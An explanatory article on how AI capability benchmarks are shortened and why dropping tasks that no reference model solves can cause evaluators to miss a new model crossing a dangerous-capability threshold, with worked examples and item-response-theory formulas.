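# Shortening AI capability benchmarks while preserving detection of threshold crossings

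## Why benchmarks are shortened and what a threshold test must do

An AI capability benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Companies, universities and government institutes run models on benchmarks to compare the models and to find out what each can do, for example whether it can fix a bug in a real software project. Each problem is called a task, or an item in psychometrics, the study of how to design and analyse tests for people. Running every task costs money, and tasks that all models pass or all models fail do not help distinguish those models. Evaluators therefore build shorter versions that leave such tasks out.

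Shortening a benchmark is sensible for comparing today's models. But some benchmarks are also used to show when a new model has become capable enough in a dangerous field to need stronger safeguards. Although a task that no current model can solve is useless for comparing current models, it may be where the next model first shows the dangerous capability. Whether a benchmark can lose most of its tasks and still serve this second purpose depends on how evaluators choose which tasks to keep and what they want to learn from the result.

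### The pass matrix

A short benchmark is a subset of the tasks in the full benchmark, chosen using results from reference models, which are models that someone has already run on every task. These results form the pass matrix, which has a row for each reference model and a column for each task. A cell holds 1 if the model passed the task and 0 if it failed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the same layout but allows fractions, so if a model succeeds in two of five attempts at a task, the cell holds 0.4. A model's full score is the average of its row, and a task's pass rate is the average of its column. Here is an invented pass matrix for three models and ten tasks.

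| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Model Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Model Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |

Tasks 1 to 3 are solved-by-all tasks and task 10 is an unsolved task. Both labels depend on which models are in the table. A weaker model added to the table might fail task 3, and a stronger one might solve task 10.

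Many recent benchmarks test agents. An agent is a model that works through a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and carries out its actions. For these benchmarks, each row of the pass matrix represents a model in a particular scaffold, and the same model may pass different tasks in another scaffold.

Benchmark operators often publish only final scores, and nobody can rebuild the pass matrix from those. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should routinely publish every response, and supports the proposal with an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to about 160,000 tasks. Without such data, an evaluator who wants a short benchmark must first pay for the reference runs.

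### What a full run costs

Some of the most detailed public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a comparison of AI agents hosted at Princeton. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 task attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. One of the benchmarks is a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real faults in open-source software. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent through those 50 tasks at $163, or $3.26 a task, and the most expensive run at $1,600. On Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate websites, the average cost was over $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in their set, out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

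Most of that money paid for a single attempt at each task. An agent that succeeds once may well fail the next time, so a careful evaluator would repeat the runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight repeats would raise the leaderboard's total cost to roughly $320,000.

Cheaper computing does not obviously solve this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the frontier models of the day rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because newer models are bigger and reason at greater length. Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly use frontier models, so the rising price applies to them.

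Still, both $163 and $20,000 are small sums for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model. Cost matters more to academic groups and safety institutes that check a company's claims with their own money, and to anyone who has to test repeatedly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review of twelve AI developers' published policies, finds that nine of them cover when or how often to evaluate, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. An evaluation that a developer wants to run after every few weeks of training has to be fast as well as cheap.

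### Thresholds, cuts and three jobs

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer, evaluator or regulator requires a different response, such as tighter security or restricted access. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, mostly described in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A benchmark produces a score, so somebody has to choose the score that represents the threshold, called the cut. ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* describes cuts as selected points on a test's score scale that people use to judge whether a score is sufficient for some purpose. Choosing a cut takes judgement about the capability, and precise measurement can't correct a badly placed one.

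An evaluator can make two mistakes about a threshold. In a missed crossing, the evaluator reports that a model is below the threshold when it is above, and a false alarm is the reverse. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write that overlooking a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, whereas a test that is too strict constrains development needlessly and may have lost its credibility by the time a real danger appears. They advise evaluators to test at the critical level and also within a margin around it, so that evaluators can see a model approaching the threshold before it crosses.

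People use short benchmarks to rank models, to predict the score a model would get on the full benchmark, and to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold. Work on shortening usually reports success at ranking or score prediction, but a subset that is good enough for those uses may not be good enough for the threshold decision.

In Ndzomga's study, shortened agent benchmarks preserved rankings more reliably than they predicted scores. Ndzomga measures ranking with Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ. The chance that a randomly chosen pair of agents is ranked in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are. Spearman's ρ is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Score prediction is measured with R², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions account for. With the best selection method for each of up to eight agent benchmarks, ρ averaged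 between 0.90 and 0.96 however Ndzomga divided the agents into those used to choose the subset and those used to test it. R² was 0.90 with one agent held out at a time but fell to 0.54 with a random fifth of the agents held out. Ndzomga therefore recommends short agent benchmarks for rankings but advises against them for absolute claims about capability, and a verdict on whether an agent has crossed a threshold is such a claim.

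Rankings hold up better because, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a task that is equally hard for every model drops out of comparisons between models that faced the same tasks. It lowers every score without changing the order. A cut is a fixed number, so if the short benchmark is harder than the full one, every model's score falls relative to the cut, and this shift does not cancel out. Educational testers have separate names for these two ways of reading a score. Ohio University's testing glossary classes comparison with a cut as criterion-referenced interpretation and comparison with other test takers as norm-referenced.

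Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably existing agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for a model in a fixed scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models across scaffolds. In their analysis, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability across scaffolds by at most about 0.1. A developer who sets a threshold for a model but tests it in only one scaffold therefore faces a source of error that does not depend on how many tasks the benchmark keeps.

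### A correct ranking with a wrong verdict

Suppose the cut for the ten-task benchmark above is 60%. Model Y passes six tasks, so it is exactly at the cut and counts as having crossed it. An evaluator then drops tasks 1, 2, 3 and 10, on which the three models do not differ, and keeps the other six.

| | Full benchmark | Verdict at 60% | Short benchmark | Verdict at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 of 10 (40%) | below | 1 of 6 (17%) | below |
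| Model Y | 6 of 10 (60%) | crossed | 3 of 6 (50%) | below |
| Model Z | 8 of 10 (80%) | crossed | 5 of 6 (83%) | crossed |

The short benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the full one (τ = 1), but it misses Y's threshold crossing. The evaluator removed three easy items that Y passed and only one that it failed, which made the benchmark harder for Y.

Since every reference model passed tasks 1 to 3 and failed task 10, the evaluator can correct the short benchmark's score by adding three passes and dividing by ten. Y then gets (3 + 3)/10, or 60%, which restores the correct verdict. Lowering the cutoff on the short benchmark from 60% to 3 of 6 has the same effect. For X, Y and Z, the corrected score exactly equals the full-benchmark score, so removing the four tasks introduces no error.

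For a new model, the repaired estimate is a guess. If model W passes everything that Z passes and also task 10, its full score is 90%. W and Z have identical results on the short benchmark, so the repaired estimate for both is 80%. With a cut at 90%, the evaluator misses W's crossing, and no calculation from the six kept tasks could have detected it. The repair can also cause false alarms. A model that passes three of the six kept tasks but fails task 2 has a full score of 50% and an estimate of 60%, so it would wrongly appear to reach a 60% cut.

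How much such errors matter depends on how close a model is to the cut. Suppose a short benchmark predicts full scores with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of five percentage points. It will almost never place a model below the cut if the model's true score is 20 points above it, but it will do so about a third of the time if the true score is only two points above. Accuracy averaged over all models can therefore be excellent even if the test is unreliable for models near the cut, which are the ones that need the test.

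### The two-parameter item response model

Counting passes treats every task alike. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics on which many shortening methods draw, instead describes how the chance of passing each task changes with ability. In its two-parameter model the probability P that a model passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the model's ability, its position on a scale that the statistical fit constructs from the pass matrix. Nobody observes θ directly; NCME's *Assessment Glossary* calls it a theoretical value. The task's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing, since θ = b makes the exponent zero and P one half. Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises near that point. With a large a, models slightly below b nearly always fail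 and models slightly above nearly always pass.

The scale has no natural unit. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the item response model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. They started by assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, so 0 is roughly an average reference model and 1 is one standard deviation better. Multiple-choice tasks require an adjustment to the formula because a language model can answer correctly by guessing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets the minimum P at 1/k for a question with k options and at zero for free-response questions.

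This is useful for thresholds because ability estimates stay on one scale even when models have taken different tasks. An evaluator can set the threshold at some value of θ, and dropping easy tasks then does not shift it, provided the fitted values of a and b are right. This solves model Y's problem more generally than adding passes back does. It does not help with model W, whose results on the short benchmark are the same as Z's under any scoring rule.

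The model also gives a measure of how much each task contributes. A task's information at ability θ is

a²P(1 − P)

and it comes from two quantities. The slope of P, which is aP(1 − P), is how much the chance of passing changes when ability changes a little. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result, P(1 − P), is how noisy that result is. Information is the slope squared divided by the variance. It is greatest at θ = b, where it equals a²/4, and it shrinks towards zero for models that are nearly certain to pass or to fail. Because a enters squared, discrimination counts for a lot. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it varied by about a factor of ten within every benchmark, which means a hundredfold difference in information between tasks at their respective best points.

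A hard task might have a = 2 and b = 3. For a model at θ = 1, which is better than most of the reference models, the exponent −a(θ − b) is 4, so P = 1/(1 + 54.6), or about 0.018. The information is 4 × 0.018 × 0.982, or about 0.07. For a model at θ = 3, P is 0.5 and the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, about 14 times as much. If the tasks are independent given ability, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total. An evaluator would need 16 such tasks to reach a standard error of 0.25 for the model at θ = 3, and about 226 for the model at θ = 1.

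An evaluator who picks tasks for their information about current models would therefore discard this one, although it is among the best available if the cut is at θ = 3. Its column in the pass matrix may well contain only zeros, since thirty reference models, all at θ = 1, would more likely than not all fail it. But the calculation assumes b = 3, and that difficulty cannot be estimated from a column of zeros. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that when a task is too hard to separate the reference models, its fitted difficulty tends towards infinity, and before fitting they remove every task on which the models' results do not vary.

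## Removing tasks by pass rate

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark requires only the pass matrix. An evaluator calculates each task's pass rate and drops the tasks on which all the reference models got the same result. A stricter version also drops tasks that nearly all the models pass or fail.

### The 0% and 100% filter, step by step

In this example, ten reference models have run all 100 tasks in a benchmark. The evaluator averages each column of the pass matrix to get each task's pass rate, and finds 40 tasks at 100% (solved-by-all), 30 at 0% (unsolved) and 30 in between (mixed). The evaluator then runs new models on only the mixed tasks. To estimate a new model's score on the full benchmark, the evaluator adds 40 passes for the solved-by-all tasks and none for the unsolved ones. A model that passes m mixed tasks therefore has an estimated full score of (40 + m)/100.

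Every reference model loses the same 40 passes, so this estimate is exact for them, as it was in the ten-task example, and their order does not change. A model that leads another by six passes on the full benchmark still leads by six on the short one, but six passes are now 20 percentage points instead of 6.

How many tasks the filter removes depends on which models are in the matrix. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed only 188 of their 5,255 tasks, and some of those had gone unanswered. They used up to 192 models of very different sizes, so almost every task was passed by some models and failed by others.

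The results are very different with a small panel of models. In *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online errands, all eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was passed by all eight. Applying the filter there would cut the number of runs by 44%, entirely by dropping unsolved tasks. In *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the underlying problem in a piece of professional work, 16 models left 107 of the 223 tasks unsolved.

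### What changes when the new model is stronger

Suppose the threshold on the 100-task benchmark is 75 passes, and a new model is stronger than all ten reference models. It would pass all 40 tasks that every reference model solved, 28 of the tasks that only some solved, and 9 of the tasks that none solved. That makes 77 passes, so it has crossed the threshold. Whether an evaluator using a shortened benchmark detects the crossing depends on which tasks they kept.

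| Tasks the evaluator runs | Passes | Cut on those tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 77 | 75 | crossed |
| 30 mixed | 28 | 35 | below |
| 30 mixed and 30 unsolved | 37 | 35 | crossed |

Using only the 30 mixed tasks, the evaluator adds 28 passes to the 40 assumed passes, reconstructs a score of 68, and misses the crossing. Even if the model had passed all 30, the reconstructed score would have been 70, still below the cut of 75.

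Dropping only the tasks that every model solves avoids this problem. The threshold moves from 75 of 100 tasks to 35 of 60, and the model passes 37, so the shortened benchmark still detects the crossing.

An evaluator who removes the tasks that every weaker model passed assumes that a stronger model will pass them too, which is usually true. An evaluator who removes the tasks that every weaker model failed assumes that the stronger model will also fail them. But that model may be more capable than any before it, and the evaluation is meant to find out whether it can now do such tasks.

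The evaluator could treat the results on the unsolved tasks as unknown instead of counting them as failures. The new model's full score is then between 68 and 98, and the cut of 75 lies inside that range, so the evaluator can't tell which side of the cut the model is on. More generally, a model that passes m mixed tasks has a full score between 40 + m and 70 + m. The upper end is below 75 only if m is 4 or less, and the lower end is never above 70. The evaluator could therefore use the 30 mixed tasks to show that a very weak model is below the cut, but could never use them to show that a model is above it.

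A lower cut, such as 60, would have been safe, because any model that passed 20 mixed tasks would have reached it regardless of its results on the unsolved tasks. Before dropping any tasks, an evaluator can check whether the short benchmark could confirm a crossing. It can do so only if the cut is no higher than the number of tasks that at least one reference model has passed, which is 70 in the example.

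In a real example, *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems from advanced mathematics courses to prove in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, none solved 59, and some but not all solved the other 153. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 281, including 66 that no other model solved.

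Suppose an evaluator had built a short benchmark from those eight before Astra existed. At that point, 125 tasks (59 + 66) would have been unsolved, and at least one of the eight would have solved the other 216. Astra passes 215 of those 216. If the 125 are counted as failures, its estimated score is 63%, but its true score is 82%. The evaluator would have missed Astra crossing any threshold from 64% to 82%.

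The evaluator would at least have had a warning, because a model that passes all but one of the kept tasks has reached the top of the scale, and its real score could be anywhere above the estimate. In the 100-task example, the model's score of 28 out of 30 is a less obvious warning of the same kind. An evaluator who reports only "68, below the cut" omits that warning.

### Dropping only the easy end

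Some benchmark builders already remove only the easiest tasks. For *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about large archives of workplace documents, tested them on three models and discarded those that all three solved. They kept questions that all three failed if further checks confirmed that an answer existed. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks for agents, applies a milder rule, discarding a category of tasks only if every agent passes every task in it.

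*MATH-Beyond* (2025) reverses the usual filter by selecting tasks that models failed. Its core subset consists of 41 problems that every model in a group of base models failed, with 1,024 attempts per problem for each model. The benchmark tests whether further training lets a base model solve problems that it could not solve before, so only the unsolved tasks are useful. Detecting a capability threshold crossing is closely related, since the evaluator wants to know whether a new model can do something that earlier ones could not.

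Counting solved-by-all tasks as passes can cause false alarms. Suppose that the new model in the example fails three of the 40 solved-by-all tasks and does as well as before on the rest. Its true count is 74, one short of the cut, but the evaluator credits it with all 40 and reports 77. Such failures are more likely when the panel is small. Guo and colleagues used only three models, and a new model is less likely to fail a task that ten or twenty models have all passed.

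It also matters whether stronger models solve nearly all the tasks that weaker models solve. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models on AutoformBench, the higher scorer solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower scorer solved, and Astra missed only one task that any other model had solved. Successes on KWBench were much more scattered. Only one of its eight best models solved each of 44 tasks, and each of the eight was the only one to solve at least two. Models with a pass rate of 5% passed some tasks that models with four times that pass rate missed. When successes are this scattered, an evaluator should run each new model on a sample of the tasks that all earlier models solved, rather than assume it would pass them all.

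The safer filter saves less. In the 100-task example the evaluator avoids 40 runs instead of 70, and the difference in cost may be proportionally larger, because failures can be expensive. Arnal and colleagues let each model spend up to $200 on a task. A model that finds a proof can stop, whereas one that doesn't may continue until it reaches the limit. The 59 tasks that none of their models solved could therefore cost up to $11,800 for each new model, which may not solve any of them either. Avoiding this expense is the main attraction of dropping unsolved tasks, and an evaluator who keeps them spends the money in case a new model solves one.

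### How weak a 0% record is

When all ten reference models fail a task, the next model may still pass it, because the usual 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 26%. If a share p of all models similar to the reference models would pass the task, the chance that ten such models all fail it is (1 − p)¹⁰. At p = 0.26 this is 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05, so a task that about a quarter of similar models can solve will still show no passes among ten models about one time in twenty.

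The bound falls slowly as models are added. If no model passes, it is 31% with 8 reference models and about 10% with 30, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. These figures assume that the models fail independently. Models from one company, or trained on much the same data, tend to fail the same tasks, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

Pooling the tasks doesn't justify lowering the bound to 1%, even though ten models and 30 unsolved tasks make 300 failures without a pass. The evaluator picked these 30 tasks out of 100 because they had no passes, so the failures can't also serve as evidence about the tasks, and new runs are needed.

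*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on 128 tasks, 83 of which the agent never solved. Modified versions of the agent then made 664 attempts at those 83 tasks and succeeded in 10 of them (1.5%), spread over seven tasks. The paper attributes these successes to chance rather than to the modifications, since a task that an agent solves in one run out of ten on average has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Dropping the unsolved tasks would therefore have lost only a little over one pass per run of the benchmark for agents of about the same strength.

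The bound applies only to models similar to the reference models, so it does not hold for a stronger one. On AutoformBench, eight failures put the upper bound on a similar model's pass rate at 31%, but Astra passed 66 (53%) of the 125 tasks that the other eight models had failed. This pattern is not specific to Lean proofs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) counted a task as unlocked when a model solved it in at least two separate attempts. Later generations of models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed, and the newly unlocked tasks tended to be the harder ones.

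The reference runs may also have been too short or too few to show what the reference models could do. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on how much text models could process on each FrontierMath problem from one million to ten million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and scores rose by 12 percentage points on average. They used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the gain varied widely between models, but a higher limit brought a similar improvement on 100 questions from another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. A task with a 0% pass rate at one token limit may therefore be solvable at a higher one.

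The effect of extra attempts is clearest on research-level mathematics questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models one attempt at each of 100 questions in May 2026, and 41 questions remained unsolved. When three of those models received twenty attempts at each question, the number of unsolved questions fell to 16. Extra attempts were therefore enough to solve 25 of the 41 questions without a stronger model.

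In September a new generation of models took one attempt at each question, and the best of them answered 91 correctly, compared with 44 for the best in May. An evaluator who had dropped the 41 unsolved questions in May could have credited any September model with at most 59 correct answers, because at least 32 of the 91 came from the dropped questions. The comparison overstates the change in the models, because the September runs allowed web search and code execution and the May runs did not. Stump and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the September models, solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without. A developer who deploys a model with those tools would still want the higher figure.

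An unsolved task may also be faulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski et al., 2026) reports that only 78 of 125 tasks without an honest pass survived its checks.

### Keeping only the tasks in the middle

A filter that removes only tasks with pass rates of 0% or 100% keeps a task that one of ten models passes, though that task does little to distinguish most pairs of models. In March 2026, Ndzomga tested a stricter rule that keeps only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. The rule is motivated by the information formula of item response theory. If all tasks discriminate equally, information depends only on p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. Information is 84% of its peak at 30% or 70%, and falls to half only at about 15% or 85%. Ndzomga chose the narrower band because it would cut benchmarks by roughly half, and fixed it before looking at how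 well it worked.

The data came from eight agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had the most agents, with 101 agents in 23 scaffolds making five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. The other seven came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and had 13 to 38 agents each, in two scaffolds, mostly with one attempt per task.

Ndzomga tested whether the rule works on other agents by selecting tasks with some agents held out, then comparing those agents' results on the selected tasks with their full scores. Ndzomga used five ways of choosing which agents to hold out, called evaluation protocols. The table lists the rank correlations (ρ and τ) and the accuracy of score prediction (R²) for each protocol, averaged over the benchmarks using the best selection method for each benchmark.

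| Agents held out | ρ | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, within a single scaffold | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| One at a time, across all scaffolds | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent, using only earlier agents | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All the agents in one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth, repeated 100 times | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

R² can fall further on a single benchmark. On Online Mind2Web, with a whole scaffold held out, R² became negative although ρ stayed above 0.90. A negative R² means that the predictions had larger squared errors than predicting the average of all agents for every agent would have had. The figures in the table are also optimistic because they are for the best selection method, and nobody knows in advance which method that will be. Averaged over all the methods, R² ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Small numbers may explain part of the drop in the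 last row, because a fifth of 13 agents is only two or three.

Keeping only tasks in the 30–70% band cut seven benchmarks from a total of 1,006 tasks to 373. The reduction ranged from 44% on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, to 70% on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems. The typical saving per agent ranged from about $10 on TAU-bench Airline to $189 on Online Mind2Web. Across the seven benchmarks, ρ averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87.

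The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four of its 65 tasks in the band. Ndzomga left it out of the main results, and ρ was 0.74 using those four tasks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports the same problem. On one set of test prompts, a 30–70% band left 84 items, too few for a fitted item response model to beat a trivial baseline.

Ndzomga also compared the band with other ways of choosing the same number of tasks. Averaged over all eight benchmarks and the protocols, ρ was 0.91 for the band, 0.89 for the easiest tasks, 0.88 for an even spread across difficulty levels, 0.84 for a step-by-step search for the most predictive set, and 0.82 for random choice. The band did no better than random choice on Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents; both reached 0.98. Its advantage came from the smaller benchmarks, where an unlucky random draw could give a much lower ρ, as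 low as 0.54 on Online Mind2Web.

The easiest tasks did so well mainly because many of them were also in the band. Most of these benchmarks are hard, so their easiest tasks have pass rates near the middle. On CoreBench Hard, every task in the easiest set was also in the band. USACO has many tasks that most agents pass, so the overlap was only 14%, and the band did clearly better than the easiest tasks.

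Ndzomga later checked bands of other widths. A band from 10% to 90% gave a ρ of about 0.98 and removed roughly 30% of the tasks. A band from 45% to 55% removed 90%, but its correlations were lower and varied more between benchmarks. For ranking, 30–70% is thus a reasonable but rough compromise.

### Why keeping the hardest tasks did so badly

Keeping the tasks with the lowest pass rates was by far the worst method in the comparison. It gave a ρ of 0.64 and an R² of −3.36, so its total squared error was more than four times what it would have been if every agent had been given the average score. When nearly all agents fail nearly all the selected tasks, their scores on the short benchmark are almost the same, which leaves little to rank them by. Ndzomga concludes that the hardest tasks contribute noise rather than signal, and that a good method succeeds mostly by leaving them out.

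Ndzomga measured how well a set of tasks reproduces the order and scores of agents on existing leaderboards, so this result does not show that hard tasks are worthless in a threshold test. The agents held out for testing came from the same leaderboards as the agents used for selection, and most were of similar strength. Tasks that almost no agent on a leaderboard can do are necessarily poor at ordering the agents on it. In the 100-task example, the unsolved tasks are also useless for ordering the ten reference models, yet they account for the whole difference between the verdict at 68 and the verdict at 77.

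Hard tasks become informative once some of the models being compared can pass them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a software engineering benchmark, has 642 tasks. Its hard subset consists of 51 tasks chosen from those that models had failed and experts had then audited. GPT-6 Astra and a Gemini model from Google are tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. An evaluator who had kept only the 591 would have missed this difference. The hard subset still does not separate the four best systems from one another, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* notes that ranking them would require harder tasks than the public set contains.

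### A band that depends on the reference models

A task's pass rate depends on which models are tested. Suppose five of ten reference models pass task A and one passes task B. The pass rates are 50% and 10%, so the evaluator keeps A and drops B. The evaluator then adds ten stronger models to the matrix, all of which pass A and eight of which pass B. The rates rise to 75% and 45%, so the evaluator now keeps B and drops A, although neither task has changed. Adding ten weak models instead would have shifted the selection towards easier tasks.

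*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this movement with a simple formal model in which a task separates systems best when its difficulty matches the capability of the strongest systems at the time. As those systems improve, the tasks they have outgrown stop separating them, and tasks that were too hard for all of them begin to. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the useful part of a benchmark is always the part near the moving frontier. Their argument is theoretical and assumes the shape of the curve, but the Leipzig questions behaved much this way over four months.

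Ndzomga's band follows the middle of whatever group of agents is in the matrix, not the frontier. In the formula p(1 − p), p is the chance that one particular agent passes a task, but the filter uses the share of all agents that pass it. The two are close only for an agent in the middle of the group.

On the item response scale, a pass-rate band of 30% to 70% can cover a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose that abilities in the reference group follow a normal distribution and that every task discriminates so sharply that models above its difficulty pass and models below it fail. The pass rate is then the share of models above the task's difficulty. A rate of 30% corresponds to a difficulty 0.52 standard deviations above the average model, and a rate of 70% to a difficulty 0.52 below it, so the band keeps only tasks within about half a standard deviation of the average. If tasks discriminate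 less sharply, the range is wider but has the same centre. The cut for a capability that no model has yet shown is probably far from that centre, and the tasks with the most information at that cut are among those the band excludes.

### Why Ndzomga rules the method out for absolute claims

The study names three situations in which the band is inappropriate: when an operator expects too few new agents to repay the cost of the reference runs, when less than 10% of the tasks fall inside the band, and when somebody needs an absolute claim about capability. The reason for the last exclusion lies in how a short score becomes a full one. Ndzomga writes the relation as

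full score ≈ α × short score + β + error

where α (alpha) is a scaling factor and β (beta) a constant shift. To preserve a ranking, it is enough that α is positive and that the errors are smaller than the gaps between agents. A comparison with a cut also needs the right values of α and β, and the evaluator can estimate those only from agents that have already run the full benchmark.

Suppose that agents in a new scaffold all score ten points higher on the full benchmark than the old conversion predicts. The short benchmark still ranks these agents correctly against each other. But if an agent's true score is less than ten points above the cut, the short benchmark places it below the cut and misses the crossing. Ndzomga's conversion, a linear regression, cannot detect the shift because it uses only the results for the kept tasks.

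Ndzomga also argues that even a full benchmark is a biased measure of capability. Its tasks are the ones its builders could collect, some graders accept wrong answers, and the score depends on the quality of the scaffold as well as the model's ability. Rankings are less affected because a shift common to all scores doesn't change their order.

On its own, that argument would count against every threshold test based on a benchmark, long or short. A developer who sets a threshold on the full benchmark must already judge what a score there means, biases included. Shortening the benchmark raises the narrower question of whether the subset leads to the same verdict as the full set. The falling R² is the relevant evidence on that question, and it comes from agents that were mostly no stronger than the reference agents. Ndzomga expects a large jump in capability to make the problem worse, because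 the selected tasks can quickly become outdated, and calls for a full run of the benchmark after such a jump.

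## Selecting tasks with fitted statistical models

A pass rate reduces a task's column in the pass matrix to one number and loses the record of which models passed. Suppose five of ten reference models pass task A and five pass task B. An evaluator learns little from running B after A if the same five models pass both, but learns more if different models pass B. Several methods use this information by fitting a statistical model to the whole pass matrix.

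*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) divides these methods into two stages. An evaluator first chooses n of the benchmark's N tasks, then learns a rule that estimates a new model's score on all N from its results on those n. Every method takes the pass matrix as input and produces a list of tasks and a prediction rule. An evaluator can choose tasks with one method and predict scores with another.

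### Clustering tasks that the same models pass

Vivek and colleagues introduced the anchor points method in 2024. It treats each task's column of results as a point in a space with one dimension per reference model, so tasks that the same models pass lie close together. K-means then sorts the points into n clusters, trying to minimize the total squared distance from the points to their cluster's centre. The evaluator keeps the most central task of each cluster and estimates the full score as an average of the results on these tasks, weighted by each cluster's share of the benchmark. If a cluster holds 12% of the tasks, a pass on its representative adds 12 percentage points to the estimated score.

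In the 100-task example, the 30 unsolved tasks have identical columns of zeros, so clustering will normally group them together and keep one to represent all 30. The strong new model, with a true score of 77, passes 9 of the 30. If the representative is one of those 9, the evaluator credits the model with all 30 tasks and estimates its score at about 98. Otherwise the estimate is about 68, and the evaluator misses the crossing at 75. The choice among the 30 is arbitrary, so the chance of a miss is 21 in 30, or 70%. Still, a pass on the one kept task would be a useful warning, which an evaluator who dropped all 30 would not get.

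### Predicting the dropped tasks with an item response model

Maia Polo and colleagues published tinyBenchmarks, also in 2024. In their method, the evaluator fits the two-parameter model to the pass matrix, choosing the values of θ, a and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The model can also use several abilities instead of one. The evaluator then clusters the tasks on their few fitted numbers instead of their columns of results.

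To score a new model, the evaluator estimates θ from the kept tasks and uses it to calculate the chance of passing each dropped task. Adding these chances to the actual passes gives a predicted total. If a model passes 12 of 20 kept tasks and its chances on the other 80 add up to 51, its estimated full score is 63%. The final estimate mixes this figure with the weighted average from the clusters, and the share that goes to the weighted average is

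B² / (B² + σ²/4n)

where B is a rough measure of the item response model's prediction error and σ² is the variance of the results in the pass matrix. The worse the item response model predicts, or the more tasks the evaluator keeps, the more the weighted average counts.

Metabench, which Kipnis and colleagues published in 2025, starts from the same kind of fit but selects tasks by how informative they are. The evaluator divides the reference models' range of abilities into n bins and keeps the most informative task for each bin. A smooth curve fitted to the reference models then converts results on the short benchmark into scores on the full one. The highest bin ends at the strongest reference model, so the evaluator never chooses a task for how well it measures abilities beyond that model's. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, tinyBenchmarks and metabench shrink leaderboards to 1–3%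 of their tasks.

An ability estimate is also a different quantity from a score. *Position* (2025) points out that models that pass equally many tasks can get different ability estimates, because the estimate also depends on the discrimination of the tasks they fail. In the two-parameter model, for models that have taken the same tasks, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ depends only on the sum of the discrimination values (a) of the tasks passed.

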